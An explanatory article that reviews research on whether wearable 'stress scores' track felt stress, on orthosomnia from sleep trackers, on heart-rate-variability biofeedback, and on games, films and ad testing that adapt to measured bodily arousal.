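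The watch produces a stress score from 0 to 100 every three minutes. Garmin's *Heart Rate Variability and Stress Level* classifies 0 to 25 as rest, 26 to 50 as low stress, 51 to 75 as medium stress and 76 to 100 as high stress. The watch gives no score during exercise, but posture and time of day may still affect the result, according to *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses*. Firstbeat does not disclose enough for outsiders to reproduce the calculation, as Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) note in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*.

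Heartbeats don't provide a pure measure of sympathetic activity, so a high stress score is better evidence that the body isn't resting than that it is preparing to fight or flee.

### What the makers say it means

Firstbeat's paper acknowledges that the body responds similarly to negative stress and to positive stress, which helps people get things done. Firstbeat doesn't claim to detect whether stress is pleasant. Garmin's *Stress Tracking* defines stress as an elevated physical state that prepares people to react quickly. But Garmin's manual tells users that the score can help them identify stressful moments in their day, which most people would take to mean moments when they felt stressed.

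Google says its Pixel Watch 4 measures skin conductance continuously and combines it with heart rate, heart-rate variability and skin temperature. According to the company, this picks up signs of both positive and negative stress, "including excitement." The help page for its Google Health app lists a promotion and a new baby as positive sources of stress. When a journalist asked the AI coach in the app for WHOOP's fitness band what its stress metric measured, the reply was that the metric reflected signals from the body rather than emotions, and that a hard workout, poor sleep or a cold could affect it (TechRadar's *I'm a smartwatch expert*).

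These descriptions fit the evidence on arousal signals fairly well, but the word "stress" does not, because few people who had just been promoted would call themselves stressed, even if their arousal was high.

### Three months of students' reports

Siepe and his colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons as part of a project to build an early warning system for depression. Students in the Netherlands wore the Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and answered short phone surveys four times a day, a method psychologists call *repeated self-report* or ecological momentary assessment. Each survey asked how stressed and tired they felt at that moment, and the morning survey also asked how well they had slept. The researchers averaged the watch's readings over the half hour around each survey, then tested whether a student's readings changed when that student's answers did.

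The number of students differs between analyses because the researchers left out anyone with too little data. The last column shows how many standard deviations the watch's reading changed when a student's answer rose by one standard deviation.

| What students rated, from 1 to 7 | What the watch recorded | Students | Change for each extra point | Standardized change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel stressed right now" | Stress score, 0 to 100 | 730 | +0.49 points | 0.026 |
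| "I feel tired right now" | "Body battery," 0 to 100 | 781 | −1.55 points | −0.082 |
| "Last night, I slept well" | Hours of sleep | 709 | +0.33 hours | 0.26 |

Garmin's "body battery" estimates how much energy a person has left, so it should fall as people feel more tired. It did, but only slightly. The link between how long people slept and how well they slept was much stronger, even though the two aren't the same thing.

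For stress, the relation was close to zero. A six-point rise in a student's rating, from "not at all" stressed to "very much" stressed, went with a score only 2.9 points higher on average (6 × 0.49). Time of day mattered far more. At the same level of reported stress, scores were about 19 points higher at the midday survey than at the morning one, and about 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. Without time of day in the analysis, stress ratings explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in scores.

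The slope also varied widely between students, with an average of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29. If the slopes followed a bell curve, as the analysis assumed, about 35 percent of the students had lower scores when they felt more stressed.

Siepe and colleagues checked whether their result depended on using a half-hour window. They tried windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each survey, and the slope stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. Using the highest reading in each window instead of the average made little difference. They had not registered their plans in advance, but it seems unlikely that another reasonable choice would have produced a strong relation.

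Press accounts overstated some of the findings and understated others. TechRadar reported no correlation for stress, but there was a tiny one that is unlikely to be due to chance. Notebookcheck said the watch's readings overlapped well with students' reports of fatigue, which overstates a standardized change of −0.082. Android Authority said good nights matched about two extra hours of sleep. The paper's figure is about 20 minutes per rating point, so a two-hour difference would require a jump from the worst rating to the best.

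### A stress score that rises with enthusiasm

Asking only about stress can't show whether excitement was raising the scores. In *Are you stressed or just excited?*, Van der Mee, Koyuncu and Lemmers-Jansen also looked at pleasant feelings. For 28 days, 95 healthy students in the Netherlands, 80 of them women, wore a Garmin watch and reported their emotions five times a day.

The score was associated with positive emotions of high and moderate intensity, but not with negative or low-intensity emotions. It fell as students felt calmer or more relaxed, and tended to rise as they felt more enthusiastic. Van der Mee and her colleagues concluded that the name "Stress Score" is incorrect and misleading to consumers. A second version of the manuscript replaced "emotions" with "mood" but kept these results. The study was published in the *Journal of Affective Disorders Reports* in 2025, and Sathyanarayana,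 Amin and colleagues (2026) report the same main finding from it in *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*.

This result is strange, because a sensor that measured arousal regardless of valence should respond to anxiety as well as to enthusiasm. Healthy students may have had too few intensely unpleasant moments for the analysis to detect a rise. Or their pleasant moments may have involved more talking, laughing and standing up, which can raise the heart rate without counting as exercise, than their anxious moments, which may have come while they sat at a desk.

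A study of exams offers some support for the second explanation. In *Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors*, Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues (2023) followed first-year medical and biomedical students through a week that ended in an important exam and through an ordinary week. The students felt worse in the exam week, but their bodily arousal was lower on average, perhaps because they spent more of the week sitting still and studying. Someone who judged by arousal alone would have thought the ordinary week was more stressful.

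The link with calm is more encouraging. It fits how the software works, since relaxation usually goes with more parasympathetic activity. A low score may therefore be a weak sign of calm, though a bored or sleepy student could also have one.

### The case for the score

The score responds to stressful tasks in a laboratory. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study with 29 people and then a preregistered study with another 60. Each person rested and did mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin Vivosmart 4 wristband and a chest strap that recorded the heart's electrical activity. Garmin's score differed reliably between the tasks and rest. It also correlated with heart rate and RMSSD from the chest strap, so it reflected real changes in heart activity.

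But mental work can change heartbeats even when it isn't stressful, which also made the WESAD results hard to interpret. This is a problem for much of the field. Sathyanarayana and colleagues reviewed 134 studies of stress detection in students, and about half used WESAD, which has only 15 participants. Google also used laboratory stressors, including a surprise math test, to develop stress detection for Fitbit (Google's *How we trained Fitbit’s Body Response feature to detect stress*).

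TechRadar defends the scores by saying that their makers mean bodily stress, so a disagreement with people's feelings is not a failure. A study cited by Siepe and colleagues partly supports this. In it, the Vivosmart 4 showed raised heart rates and stress scores after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch had presumably detected a response to the vaccine that these people could not feel. A score that picks up such responses might be useful for deciding when to rest. But if the score means only bodily stress, it can't be said to measure how someone's day is going, which is how Garmin invites people to use it in its manual.

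The students' answers may also not have been a good standard, since a single question can't capture everything people mean by stress. Their ratings averaged only 2.4 out of 7, and the researchers had excluded people with moderate or severe depression, among others. The data may therefore contain few moments of extreme stress, such as panic attacks, when the score might do better.

Careless or inconsistent answers are a weaker excuse. Random errors shrink an association in a predictable way:

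observed association = true association × √(reliability of survey × reliability of watch)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that isn't random error. If it were only 0.5 for both the survey and the watch, the true association would be the observed 0.026 divided by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.05, which is still tiny. The students' answers to a single question about sleep followed the watch's readings ten times as closely.

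### Valence, or something else?

The first explanation Siepe and colleagues list is that the score doesn't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal, and Eiko Fried, the senior researcher, made the same point to the press. This is certainly part of the problem, since van der Mee's students had higher scores when they felt good in an energetic way, but it can't be the whole problem.

Imagine a watch that measures arousal perfectly and ignores valence. It gives a student 50 whenever she is stressed or excited and 30 whenever she is calm. (These numbers are invented.) If *c* is the share of her unstressed moments in which she is calm, then

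average score when unstressed = 30*c* + 50(1 − *c*) = 50 − 20*c*

and her score is 20*c* points higher when she is stressed. If she is calm for three quarters of her unstressed moments, the gap is 15 points. For the gap to shrink to the 3 points that Siepe and colleagues found between the lowest and highest ratings, she would have to be calm for only 15 percent of them and excited for the other 85 percent. Few students live like that.

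So the score must also be a poor measure of how aroused people feel in daily life. The sensor probably accounts for some of this. A chest electrocardiogram measures heart-rate variability more accurately than a wristband, according to *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults*. For a typical student in Siepe's study, 42 percent of the stress readings were missing, because the watch was off the wrist, had too little data or had detected exercise. If someone paced around the kitchen during an argument, the watch might not record a score. The Vivosmart 4 also dates from about 2018, and newer sensors may be better.

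The algorithm also seems to lose information. In a laboratory study by Rosenbach and colleagues, plain heart rate had the strongest association with how stressed people said they felt, while Garmin's score was only marginally useful. Siepe and colleagues also found an artificial break in the scores at 25, the top of the resting band, with about 57 percent of all readings at or below it. They suspect that Garmin may be trying to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed, in which case some mild stress would appear as rest.

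Time of day has the largest measured influence, and it affects the body itself. The morning survey may often have reached students who were still in bed or had just got up, while the later ones reached them after hours of walking, eating and talking. A better sensor would not remove such effects. Software could subtract each person's usual pattern for the time of day, but Siepe and colleagues had already adjusted for time of day when they estimated the slope of 0.49.

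Felt stress may be easier to detect in a wearer's data over longer periods, such as a month, than over half an hour. Presby and colleagues (2025) found that higher reported stress preceded higher resting heart rates and lower heart-rate variability in daily life.

No study has measured how much each cause contributes. Such a study would require participants to wear a watch and a chest electrocardiogram together, and to report their posture, their activity, and how activated and how pleasant they feel. Better sensors and algorithms could then improve the measurement of arousal, but they would not measure valence. The skin conductance sensor on the Pixel Watch 4 is unlikely to measure valence either, because skin conductance also mainly follows arousal.

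When Google's Pixel Watch 4 detects signs of stress, it sends a notification prompting the wearer to think about how they are feeling, and the app combines bodily signals with moods that people log themselves. Van der Mee told VU Amsterdam, in *Smartwatches' Stress Monitors Fail to Distinguish Between Excitement and Stress* (2023), that a more neutral label should replace "stress," though Dutch doesn't have one yet. In English, "arousal score" would be accurate.

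## People who optimize their own wearable scores

Some people will try to improve the number on their watch, whatever the company calls it. The best-documented cases concern sleep, which trackers estimate mainly from movement and heartbeats. People who try to raise their sleep scores show what can happen when someone optimizes a signal from their own body, although these scores measure neither arousal nor happiness. Other products show people a live reading of their heart-rate variability or brain activity and encourage them to change it.

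### Orthosomnia

*Orthosomnia* is an anxious pursuit of perfect sleep data. The psychologist Kelly Glazer Baron and her colleagues coined the word in *Orthosomnia* (2017), a report on three patients. It means "correct sleep," and they modeled it on "orthorexia," an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating.

Insomnia, by contrast, is trouble falling or staying asleep that happens often enough to affect a person's days. Orthosomnia can accompany insomnia or lead to it, according to Northwestern Medicine, but someone can also worry about bad sleep data after a good night. One of Baron's patients, a 27-year-old woman, had her brain waves recorded overnight in a laboratory, and the recording showed plenty of deep sleep. She trusted her Fitbit's poor reading instead. Orthosomnia is not yet an established disorder, according to a 2026 editorial also titled *Orthosomnia*.

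Ordinary tracker use is far more common than orthosomnia. In the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's *Sleep Prioritization Survey 2025 Using Sleep Tracking Devices* (2026), 48 percent of 2,007 American adults said they had used a sleep tracker. *Changing Sleep Routine Because of a Sleep Tracker* (2026), another release from the same survey, reports that 55 percent, presumably of those users, had changed their behavior because of what they learned. Someone who gives up late coffee after noticing that it shortens his sleep by an hour is also optimizing, but he doesn't have orthosomnia.

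### One patient's eight hours

Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* describes another of Baron's patients, "Mr. R," a man of about 40 whose girlfriend gave him a tracker. Since starting a new job several years earlier, he had sometimes slept badly and felt tired, irritable and absentminded the next day. He concluded from the tracker's data that he felt this way only after sleeping less than eight hours, so he tried to reach eight every night. He now felt pressure to meet that goal when he went to bed, and his growing anxiety probably made it harder to sleep.

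All three patients also spent more time in bed to raise their sleep totals, the opposite of what sleep therapists recommend. Baron and her colleagues, quoted by Tech.co, thought this might have made the patients' insomnia worse. The extra time in bed can still improve the score, because a tracker may count reading in bed as sleep.

Suppose that a man sleeps 6.5 of the 7 hours he spends in bed, and that his tracker counts half his waking time as sleep. (These numbers are invented.) If he stays in bed for 9 hours and sleeps only 15 minutes more, then

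recorded sleep before: 6.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.75 hours

recorded sleep after: 6.75 + 0.5 × 2.25 ≈ 7.9 hours

The tracker shows more than an hour of extra sleep, but he spends most of his added time in bed, an hour and three quarters, lying awake.

Baron's third patient, a 69-year-old man, did better. His tracker helped lead to a diagnosis of sleep apnea, and he was able to stop taking sleep medication.

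### How common is it?

Estimates of how common orthosomnia is depend heavily on how it is defined. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, surveyed 523 adults, 81 percent of them women, with a median age of 21. They counted people as having orthosomnia if they regularly used a wearable sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, did not have severe general anxiety, and scored high on a questionnaire about worry over sleep. That questionnaire has no standard cutoff, so they tried several. The last column gives cases as a share of the 137 tracker users without severe anxiety.

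| Minimum score for worry about sleep (range 10 to 50) | Cases | Share of everyone surveyed | Share of these tracker users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6 | 1% | 4% |
| 40 | 16 | 3% | 12% |
| 35 | 45 | 9% | 33% |
| 30 | 73 | 14% | 53% |

The cutoff of 30 is too low to be useful, since the median score in the whole sample was 31. Even with a cutoff of 40, the definition doesn't require the worry to be related to the tracker. A woman who has slept badly for 20 years and bought a smartwatch for running could qualify. Tracker users did worry more about sleep than other people, with a median score of 35 compared with 30, but worried people may also be more likely to buy trackers.

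*Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item questionnaire, developed from the answers of 994 people in the United Kingdom and tested on another 473. Half the items concern preoccupation with sleep that interferes with life, such as annoying friends by talking about it too much. The other half concern rigid routines. The researchers dropped two items about sleep apps because they formed a separate factor too small to keep, so a person could score high without owning a tracker.

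The results suggest that orthosomnia differs from insomnia. Interference correlated more strongly with symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder (0.51) than with insomnia symptoms (0.28), and rigidity did not correlate with insomnia symptoms. The scale has no cutoff yet, so researchers can't use it to estimate how many people have orthosomnia.

*Sleep in the age of technology* (Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,002 Norwegian adults, 461 of whom had used sleep apps. Of these users, 76 (16 percent) said an app had made them more worried about their sleep, 12 (3 percent) said it had worsened their sleep, and 61 (13 percent) said it had improved their sleep. (These totals combine the paper's figures for men and women, since the percentages it gives for all users match those for men alone.) Worry was most common among the young, reported by 23.5 percent of users aged 18 to 35 and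 4.7 percent of those over 65. People with insomnia reported more negative effects than other users. The survey didn't measure orthosomnia, but it suggests that sleep apps worry a sizable minority of users and that few believe the apps worsen their sleep.

### False sleep scores

A bad score might do harm even when it is wrong. RAND's *When My Sleep Tracker Glitched* (2025) describes a researcher who had studied sleep for 20 years and whose mattress usually scored her sleep at 90 to 95 percent. One morning it showed 35, and she began to wonder if she was getting ill.

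Christina Draganich and Kristi Erdal tested the effect of such feedback in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (2014). They gave participants made-up figures for how much of the night they had spent in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They told some of the 164 participants 28.7 percent, which they described as above average, and others 16.2 percent, which they described as below average. People told they had slept well did better than those told the opposite at adding a rapid series of spoken numbers and at listing words that begin with a given letter. Participants' own opinions of how they had slept didn't predict their results. The false figures had no effect on two other tests, which involved remembering digits and matching symbols to numbers.

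In 2018, Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues gave false tracker feedback to 63 people with insomnia. According to the University of Melbourne's *All I want for Christmas is a good night's sleep*, those told they had slept poorly reported worse daytime functioning and more sleepiness and fatigue than those told they had slept well, regardless of how they had actually slept. This comparison can't show whether the bad news harmed people or the good news helped them.

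*Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal or subjective sleep continuity*, a pilot study of healthy sleepers, had a different result. Participants' minds were no busier at bedtime after false poor scores, and they didn't judge their sleep to be more broken. Healthy sleepers may not be bothered by a bad score that would upset someone with insomnia, though the pilot also measured different things, at night rather than during the day.

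If false scores change how people feel, a tracker company could make its customers feel more rested by inflating their scores, though no one knows how long that would work. The score and the feeling would also no longer be independent evidence for a wearer who checks the score before deciding how he feels.

### Raising heart-rate variability by breathing

Heart-rate variability biofeedback shows people their heart rhythm as they breathe, so they can learn to make it vary more. Most people's heart rate varies most at about six breaths a minute. *A Narrative Review of the Efficacy of Interventions for Emotional Dysregulation* explains that the equipment finds the best breathing rate for each person and prompts them to follow it.

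The technique works through a reflex that steadies blood pressure. *Efficacy and Methodology of Remote Heart Rate Variability Biofeedback Interventions* describes how sensors in the arteries slow the heart when pressure rises and let it speed up when pressure falls. Breathing makes the pressure rise and fall, and the heart responds about five seconds later. At six breaths a minute, each breath lasts ten seconds, so the delayed response coincides with the next half of the breath and makes the heart rate rise and fall more widely.

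People can do all of this without feeling calm. Someone dreading a phone call can breathe at the same pace and get a high score.

### The case against meditation wearables

Joy Bose, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, argues that this is a flaw in the whole class of products. Bose (2026), in *Why Meditation Wearables Fail*, presents no new data. The paper borrows the idea of *reward misspecification* from machine learning, where it means rewarding a system for something other than what its designers want. In simplified form, the claim is

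strategy with the highest expected score ≠ strategy with the highest expected benefit

A user who practices for many sessions will drift toward the strategy on the left. Bose describes three ways in which this goes wrong.

The first is *proxy mismatch*, in which the signal doesn't correspond to the benefit. The Muse headband records brain activity and plays soothing sounds when it classifies the user as calm, but drowsiness can also produce a calm reading. Bose also used the Unyte IOM2, whose game advances as the player breathes slowly, and points out that a player could succeed while planning a shopping list.

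*Strategy shortcutting* occurs when users find an easier way to produce the signal. Small jaw movements and changes in head position can alter a headband's readings, and a user may learn one of these tricks without realizing it. Bose worries most about people who suppress their emotions, arguing that this lowers skin conductance and other signs of arousal. That example is doubtful, because in a 1993 experiment by James Gross and Robert Levenson, people who hid their reactions to a disgusting film showed signs of more sympathetic activity, including higher skin conductance, than people who simply watched.

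In *transfer failure*, a user learns a real skill but can't use it without the device. Bose proposes a ten-week program in which users meditate without the device for the last two weeks. Bose would count the program a success only if they then noticed their minds wandering sooner than they had at the start. The device would give no scores or pleasant sounds, only a neutral tone when it detected mind-wandering. Bose says this leaves no reward that users could get by a shortcut, but silence would be a reward for anyone who disliked the tone, and they might be able to silence it by clenching their jaw.

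### Does biofeedback help anyway?

Trials of heart-rate variability biofeedback are more encouraging than you would expect from Bose's argument. In 2017, Vera Goessl, Joshua Curtiss and Stefan Hofmann pooled 24 studies with 484 participants and found that biofeedback reduced stress and anxiety by 0.83 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions, a large effect. A later meta-analysis by Paul Lehrer and colleagues, which the review of remote biofeedback summarizes, found small to medium benefits for anxiety, depression, anger and performance. *A meta-analysis on heart rate variability biofeedback and depressive symptoms* (Pizzoli, Marzorati and colleagues, 2021) combined 14 studies of adult patients and found a medium effect.

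Bose accepts that biofeedback has moderate effects on stress and anxiety, but says that few studies have tested whether the benefits last in daily life without the device, and that their results conflict.

A recent trial shows why a comparison group matters. *Physiological adaptation during heart rate variability biofeedback in young adults* (Panayotova and Velikova, 2026) followed 47 students at a medical university for about three months. The biofeedback group trained for half an hour twice a week. Their stress, anxiety and depression fell by 1.28 to 1.86 standard deviations, a large improvement for any treatment. But the differences between the groups narrowed, so much of that improvement may have come from something other than biofeedback. The biofeedback group still had more students whose symptoms fell by at least 20 percent.

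People in these trials also know they are getting biofeedback. If a false sleep score can change how tired someone feels, a high heart rhythm score might make them feel calmer. Comparing biofeedback with breathing at the same pace without a screen would show how much the score contributes.

Still, the results expose a gap in Bose's argument. A score can be a poor measure of calm and still be worth raising, if the easiest way to raise it is good for people. Slow breathing probably helps, but lying awake in bed, which raised the sleep totals of Baron's patients, probably harmed them.

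### What the wearer can feel

People who optimize their own scores have some protection, because they experience the results themselves. Mr. R knew whether he was tired and anxious, and he could have stopped using the tracker. In *Sleep tracking and sleepmaxxing change bedtime behaviors*, the American Academy of Sleep Medicine recommends milder measures, such as checking the data only in the morning and not obsessing over it.

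This protection is far from complete. The woman who trusted her Fitbit over a laboratory no longer checked her score against other evidence, and the false-feedback experiments suggest that a score can change the feelings a wearer would check it against. But a program that set Mr. R's alarm and bedroom lights to raise his recorded sleep would lack even this protection. It would keep him in bed as long as the total kept rising, unless he told it he felt worse or switched it off.

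## Games, films and advertising tuned to measured arousal

A program that measured Mr. R's sleep, adjusted his alarm and lights, and then measured his sleep again would be a *closed loop*. Some video games already use one. A sensor records signals from the player's body, software estimates the player's state, the game changes in response, and the sensor records the player's reaction. The cycle can repeat many times a minute, and the player never has to look at a score.

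A feedback loop's effect on the player depends on its target. If a player's skin conductance rises during a zombie attack, a loop designed to raise arousal sends more zombies. A loop designed to hold arousal within a band sends more until the reading reaches an upper limit, then eases off. A game that rewards calm takes away points until the reading falls. All three can run without information about whether the player is enjoying the attack.

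Few studies describe a game that estimates the player's state, changes in response and has been tested on people. Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca (2025), in *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation*, screened 672 records on adaptive games and horror, stress or anxiety, and found only 23. Twenty of the 23 games adjusted difficulty, including five of the seven that aimed at an emotion. Most relied on game data such as deaths and missed jumps, and only seven used bodily signals. The search terms were narrow, so the review missed some biofeedback games.

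### Valve's experiments

*Biofeedback in Gameplay* (Ambinder, 2011) describes several experiments at the game company Valve, where Ambinder worked as a psychologist. One used *Left 4 Dead 2*, in which a team of survivors fights off zombies. Software called the AI Director times the zombie attacks to create peaks and lulls. It normally estimates each player's tension with a number that rises when something bad happens in the game and then decays toward zero.

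Ambinder's team replaced this estimate with the player's actual skin conductance. The readings affected when mobs arrived and which boss zombies appeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game Developers Conference 2011*. The target was arousal that rose and fell, not the highest possible reading.

Players rated how enjoyable, frustrating and challenging the session had been, and Ambinder reports that they enjoyed the game more when it used measured rather than estimated arousal. His slides don't give the number of players or the size of the difference. They include what appear to be correlations between players' ratings and seven summaries of their skin conductance, such as the number of responses and their average size. For ratings of excitement, all seven correlations are between −0.10 and 0.07. If the game did become more fun, it was probably not because skin conductance indicated how much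 fun players were having. The attacks may have been better timed, since a zombie startles players more when they have just calmed down.

Another experiment used the shooting game *Alien Swarm*. Players had four minutes to kill 100 enemies, and the game moved faster when they showed signs of nervousness, as Engadget's *Valve measures sweat during Left 4 Dead play* (2013) reported. More exactly, the countdown sped up as skin conductance rose and returned to normal when the player relaxed. This rewarded calm, but it could also make calm harder to achieve, because a faster countdown is itself exciting. Ambinder calls this a positive feedback loop. In a simplified version,

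arousal a minute later = arousal now × (1 + *g* − *d*)

where *g* is the share added by the faster countdown and *d* is the share that wears off. If *g* is 0.3 and *d* is 0.2, arousal grows by 10 percent a minute and is 46 percent higher after four minutes. If *g* is only 0.1, it shrinks by 10 percent a minute. (These numbers are invented.) Ambinder found that adding a decay factor helped, but his slides give no enjoyment ratings for this game.

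The experiment he describes as the most enjoyable only showed players each other's signals. They took great satisfaction in seeing an opponent's reading spike.

### Holding arousal in a band

HeartFortress, a virtual-reality game that Paweł Jemioło and Adrian Kuśmierek presented in 2025, pushes arousal up when it is low and down when it is high. According to Lin, Jing and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping the Landscape of Affective Extended Reality*, the game adds enemies and spreads them over a wider area when skin conductance suggests that arousal is falling. When heart rate is high, it slows the enemies down.

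The slowing follows a logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. One such curve, with invented numbers, is

enemy speed = full speed / (1 + e^((heart rate − 100) / 5))

When the player's heart rate is 90 beats per minute, the enemies move at 88 percent of full speed. At 100 they move at half speed, and at 110 they move at 12 percent. They slow gradually as the heart rate rises, instead of suddenly when it crosses a threshold.

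The two rules can conflict. Swinging the arms raises the heart rate, so an energetic but bored player might face more enemies, but slower ones. A happily absorbed, physically relaxed player might also face more enemies, because this kind of loop treats contentment as a lack of engagement.

Ninety percent of the people who tested HeartFortress noticed changes in the number of enemies, and 70 percent noticed changes in the enemies' speed. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that players appreciated the game's responsiveness. But players can notice extra enemies and dislike them, so these figures don't measure enjoyment.

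Lin and colleagues reviewed 82 papers on virtual and augmented reality systems that use bodily signals to represent or respond to emotion. Only 52 of the papers measured users' emotions when evaluating the system. In one study, showing people their bodily data improved the game but also made it "incredibly stressful," which shows that a player can value an experience that is partly unpleasant.

### Rewarding calm

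*Nevermind*, a psychological thriller, gets harder as the player becomes more stressed. *Psychophysiology in games* (2016) lists skin conductance and heart activity among the signals the game can use. Players have to calm down to make it easier, but a frightened player has the same problem as in *Alien Swarm*, because the added difficulty may also be frightening.

Some games of this type do seem to teach calm. *Can You Keep Calm?* (Hossan, Tasnim and Eishita, 2025) describes an experiment by Larkin and colleagues in which some players' scores depended on their heart rates. Tying the score to heart rate made players' hearts speed up less during the game and during mental arithmetic afterward. Bose doubts that many meditation wearables can produce a benefit that carries over to a different task. The paper also mentions *Caroline*, a horror game that gets harder when players are stressed and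 easier when they are calm. Players found it more motivating than a version that did not adapt.

Hossan and colleagues built a game that relieves stress by becoming easier, although its title suggests that it rewards calm. It imitates *Flappy Bird*, in which the player taps a phone to steer a bird through gaps between moving pillars. A smartwatch measures the player's heart rate, and if it rises more than 5 beats per minute above its level before the game, the pillars slow by 30 percent. A player could also slow the pillars by doing jumping jacks first, since exercise raises heart rate too.

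Twenty-five people played three versions of the game. The basic version had no score and no heart-rate control. Another added both, and a third also set a target of 30 pillars. Positive feelings were highest in the version with a target, and negative feelings were lowest in the one with heart-rate control but no target. Both kinds of feeling differed reliably across the versions. Because the basic version lacked a score as well as heart-rate control, players may have enjoyed seeing their progress rather than having the game respond to their heart rates. The scores for positive feelings came from the questionnaire that Watson helped write, which doesn't ask about calm.

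Hossan and colleagues say that players' hearts reacted less in the version with a target, but the difference between versions was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.067). The version with heart-rate control and no target produced about the same heart response as the basic game. So there is little evidence that slowing the pillars calmed players.

### Do adaptive games make people happier?

A better test compares the same game with and without adaptation and asks players how they felt. For example, *Vanishing scares* (Nogueira, Torres and colleagues, 2016) compared three versions of the horror game *Vanish*, two of which changed with players' bodily signals. The table shows this and three other experiments that Lopes and colleagues summarize.

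| Game | What the changes depended on | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vanish* | Heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscles | 24 | Affected tension, immersion, and positive and negative feelings |
| Shooter with alien attacks | Brain activity, heart rate and performance | 31 | No adaptive version clearly beat fixed difficulty |
| Platform game | Skin conductance and performance | Up to 132 | More players completed levels, and the difficulty suited them better |
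| Arcade action game | Attacks blocked and deaths | 158 | Players felt better than with either comparison version |

The arcade game, which used no bodily sensor, produced the clearest gain in pleasantness. Its designers, Croissant and colleagues, first asked a separate group of 161 people how pleasant and how activated they felt while playing. They used the answers to build a model that estimated players' feelings from events in the game, and then adjusted the speed of enemy attacks accordingly. The games are too different to allow a fair comparison of sensors and game data, but the arcade game had an advantage over a heart-rate loop because its designers had asked people how pleasant they felt.

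Bodily control can also be fun for reasons unrelated to arousal. Silva (2014), in *Multimodal vs. Unimodal Physiological Control in Videogames for Enhanced Realism and Depth*, built a shooting game that players controlled with their bodies, for example by steadying their breathing to steady a gun. The 32 players found both bodily versions more fun than a keyboard and mouse. They may have enjoyed the novelty, or the realism of holding their breath underwater. Most participants also said they enjoyed the game in *A Biofeedback Game with Physical Actions*, which penalized players whose skin conductance showed that they weren't calm enough to attack. Neither result shows that keeping arousal at a particular level makes people happier.

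### Films that change with the viewer

A film usually plays the same way whatever the audience feels. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (Bellemare-Pepin, Thölke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses generative AI to alter a film's images as someone watches, while the plot, dialogue and order of scenes stay the same. The researchers demonstrated it on the 1931 *Frankenstein* and a 1936 Popeye cartoon.

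The viewer wears electrodes that record brain activity. Software calculates how complex the signal has been over the past two seconds, roughly by counting the different patterns in it, so an irregular signal scores higher than one that alternates regularly between high and low. The software compares the result with the viewer's running average, then uses it to choose between two written prompts and to set how strongly the AI model transforms each frame. It updates the measurement 30 times a second, but consecutive two-second windows overlap by 98 percent, so the pictures respond to a smoothed signal.

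Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose brain activity over heart signals because they consider heart signals slower and less specific to what a viewer is thinking. More complex brain activity has been linked to alert wakefulness and psychedelic drugs, among other states, so complexity isn't a measure of enjoyment either. The researchers present the system as a proof of concept and did not test its effects on engagement or emotion.

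ReTiNA-Cinema is a closed loop in which the viewer's brain activity changes the picture, and the picture may change the brain activity. It isn't an optimizer, because the software doesn't keep whatever produced the strongest response. Adding a rule to do that would be fairly simple, and the software could then try images that no filmmaker had planned, whereas the AI Director in *Left 4 Dead 2* could only rearrange zombies that Valve had already designed.

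### Expressions on camera

Electrodes are inconvenient for players and viewers at home, but many people have a webcam. Camera-based expression coding, or *facial coding*, uses software to find landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, and track how they move. Many programs classify the movements using the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of visible muscle actions that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Some then label combinations of movements as joy or anger. Unlike facial EMG, a camera can't detect contractions too weak to move the skin.

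Game Developer reported that *Nevermind* added webcam support using software from Affectiva. Erin Reynolds, the game's creator, wrote on Affectiva's blog that players' faces showed anger, disgust and concentration, not just fear, so her team combined several expressions into a single signal. A combined signal may suit a game that tries to be disturbing, but webcam software, like facial EMG, can misclassify concentration as displeasure.

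Inferring emotion from facial movement is the weak step. In a 2019 review, Barrett and her colleagues concluded that people scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they aren't. Players can pose expressions too. Northeastern Global News describes *Rekindle*, a game in which players collect memories by displaying particular emotions. The game works because people can make a sad face on request, which also makes a sad face imperfect evidence of sadness.

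### Testing advertisements

*Neuromarketing* uses measurements of the brain and body to study how people respond to products and advertisements. A company might record volunteers' skin conductance, heart rate and facial expressions while they watch a 30-second commercial. Skin conductance can show which moments provoked a reaction. A brief slowing of the heart can suggest that something caught their attention, and facial coding can suggest whether they found it pleasant. If the company edits the commercial, tests it again and keeps the version with the higher reading, the process is a slow closed loop, though each round may use different viewers.

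Advertisers care about sales, so the important question is whether these measurements predict them better than a survey does. Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures* (2015). They measured responses to television commercials using surveys, implicit tests, eye tracking, bodily signals including heart rate and skin conductance, electrical brain recordings and brain scans. They then compared the results with each commercial's advertising elasticity, estimated from real sales data:

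advertising elasticity = percentage change in sales / percentage change in advertising

An elasticity of 0.1, for example, means that 10 percent more advertising brings 1 percent more sales.

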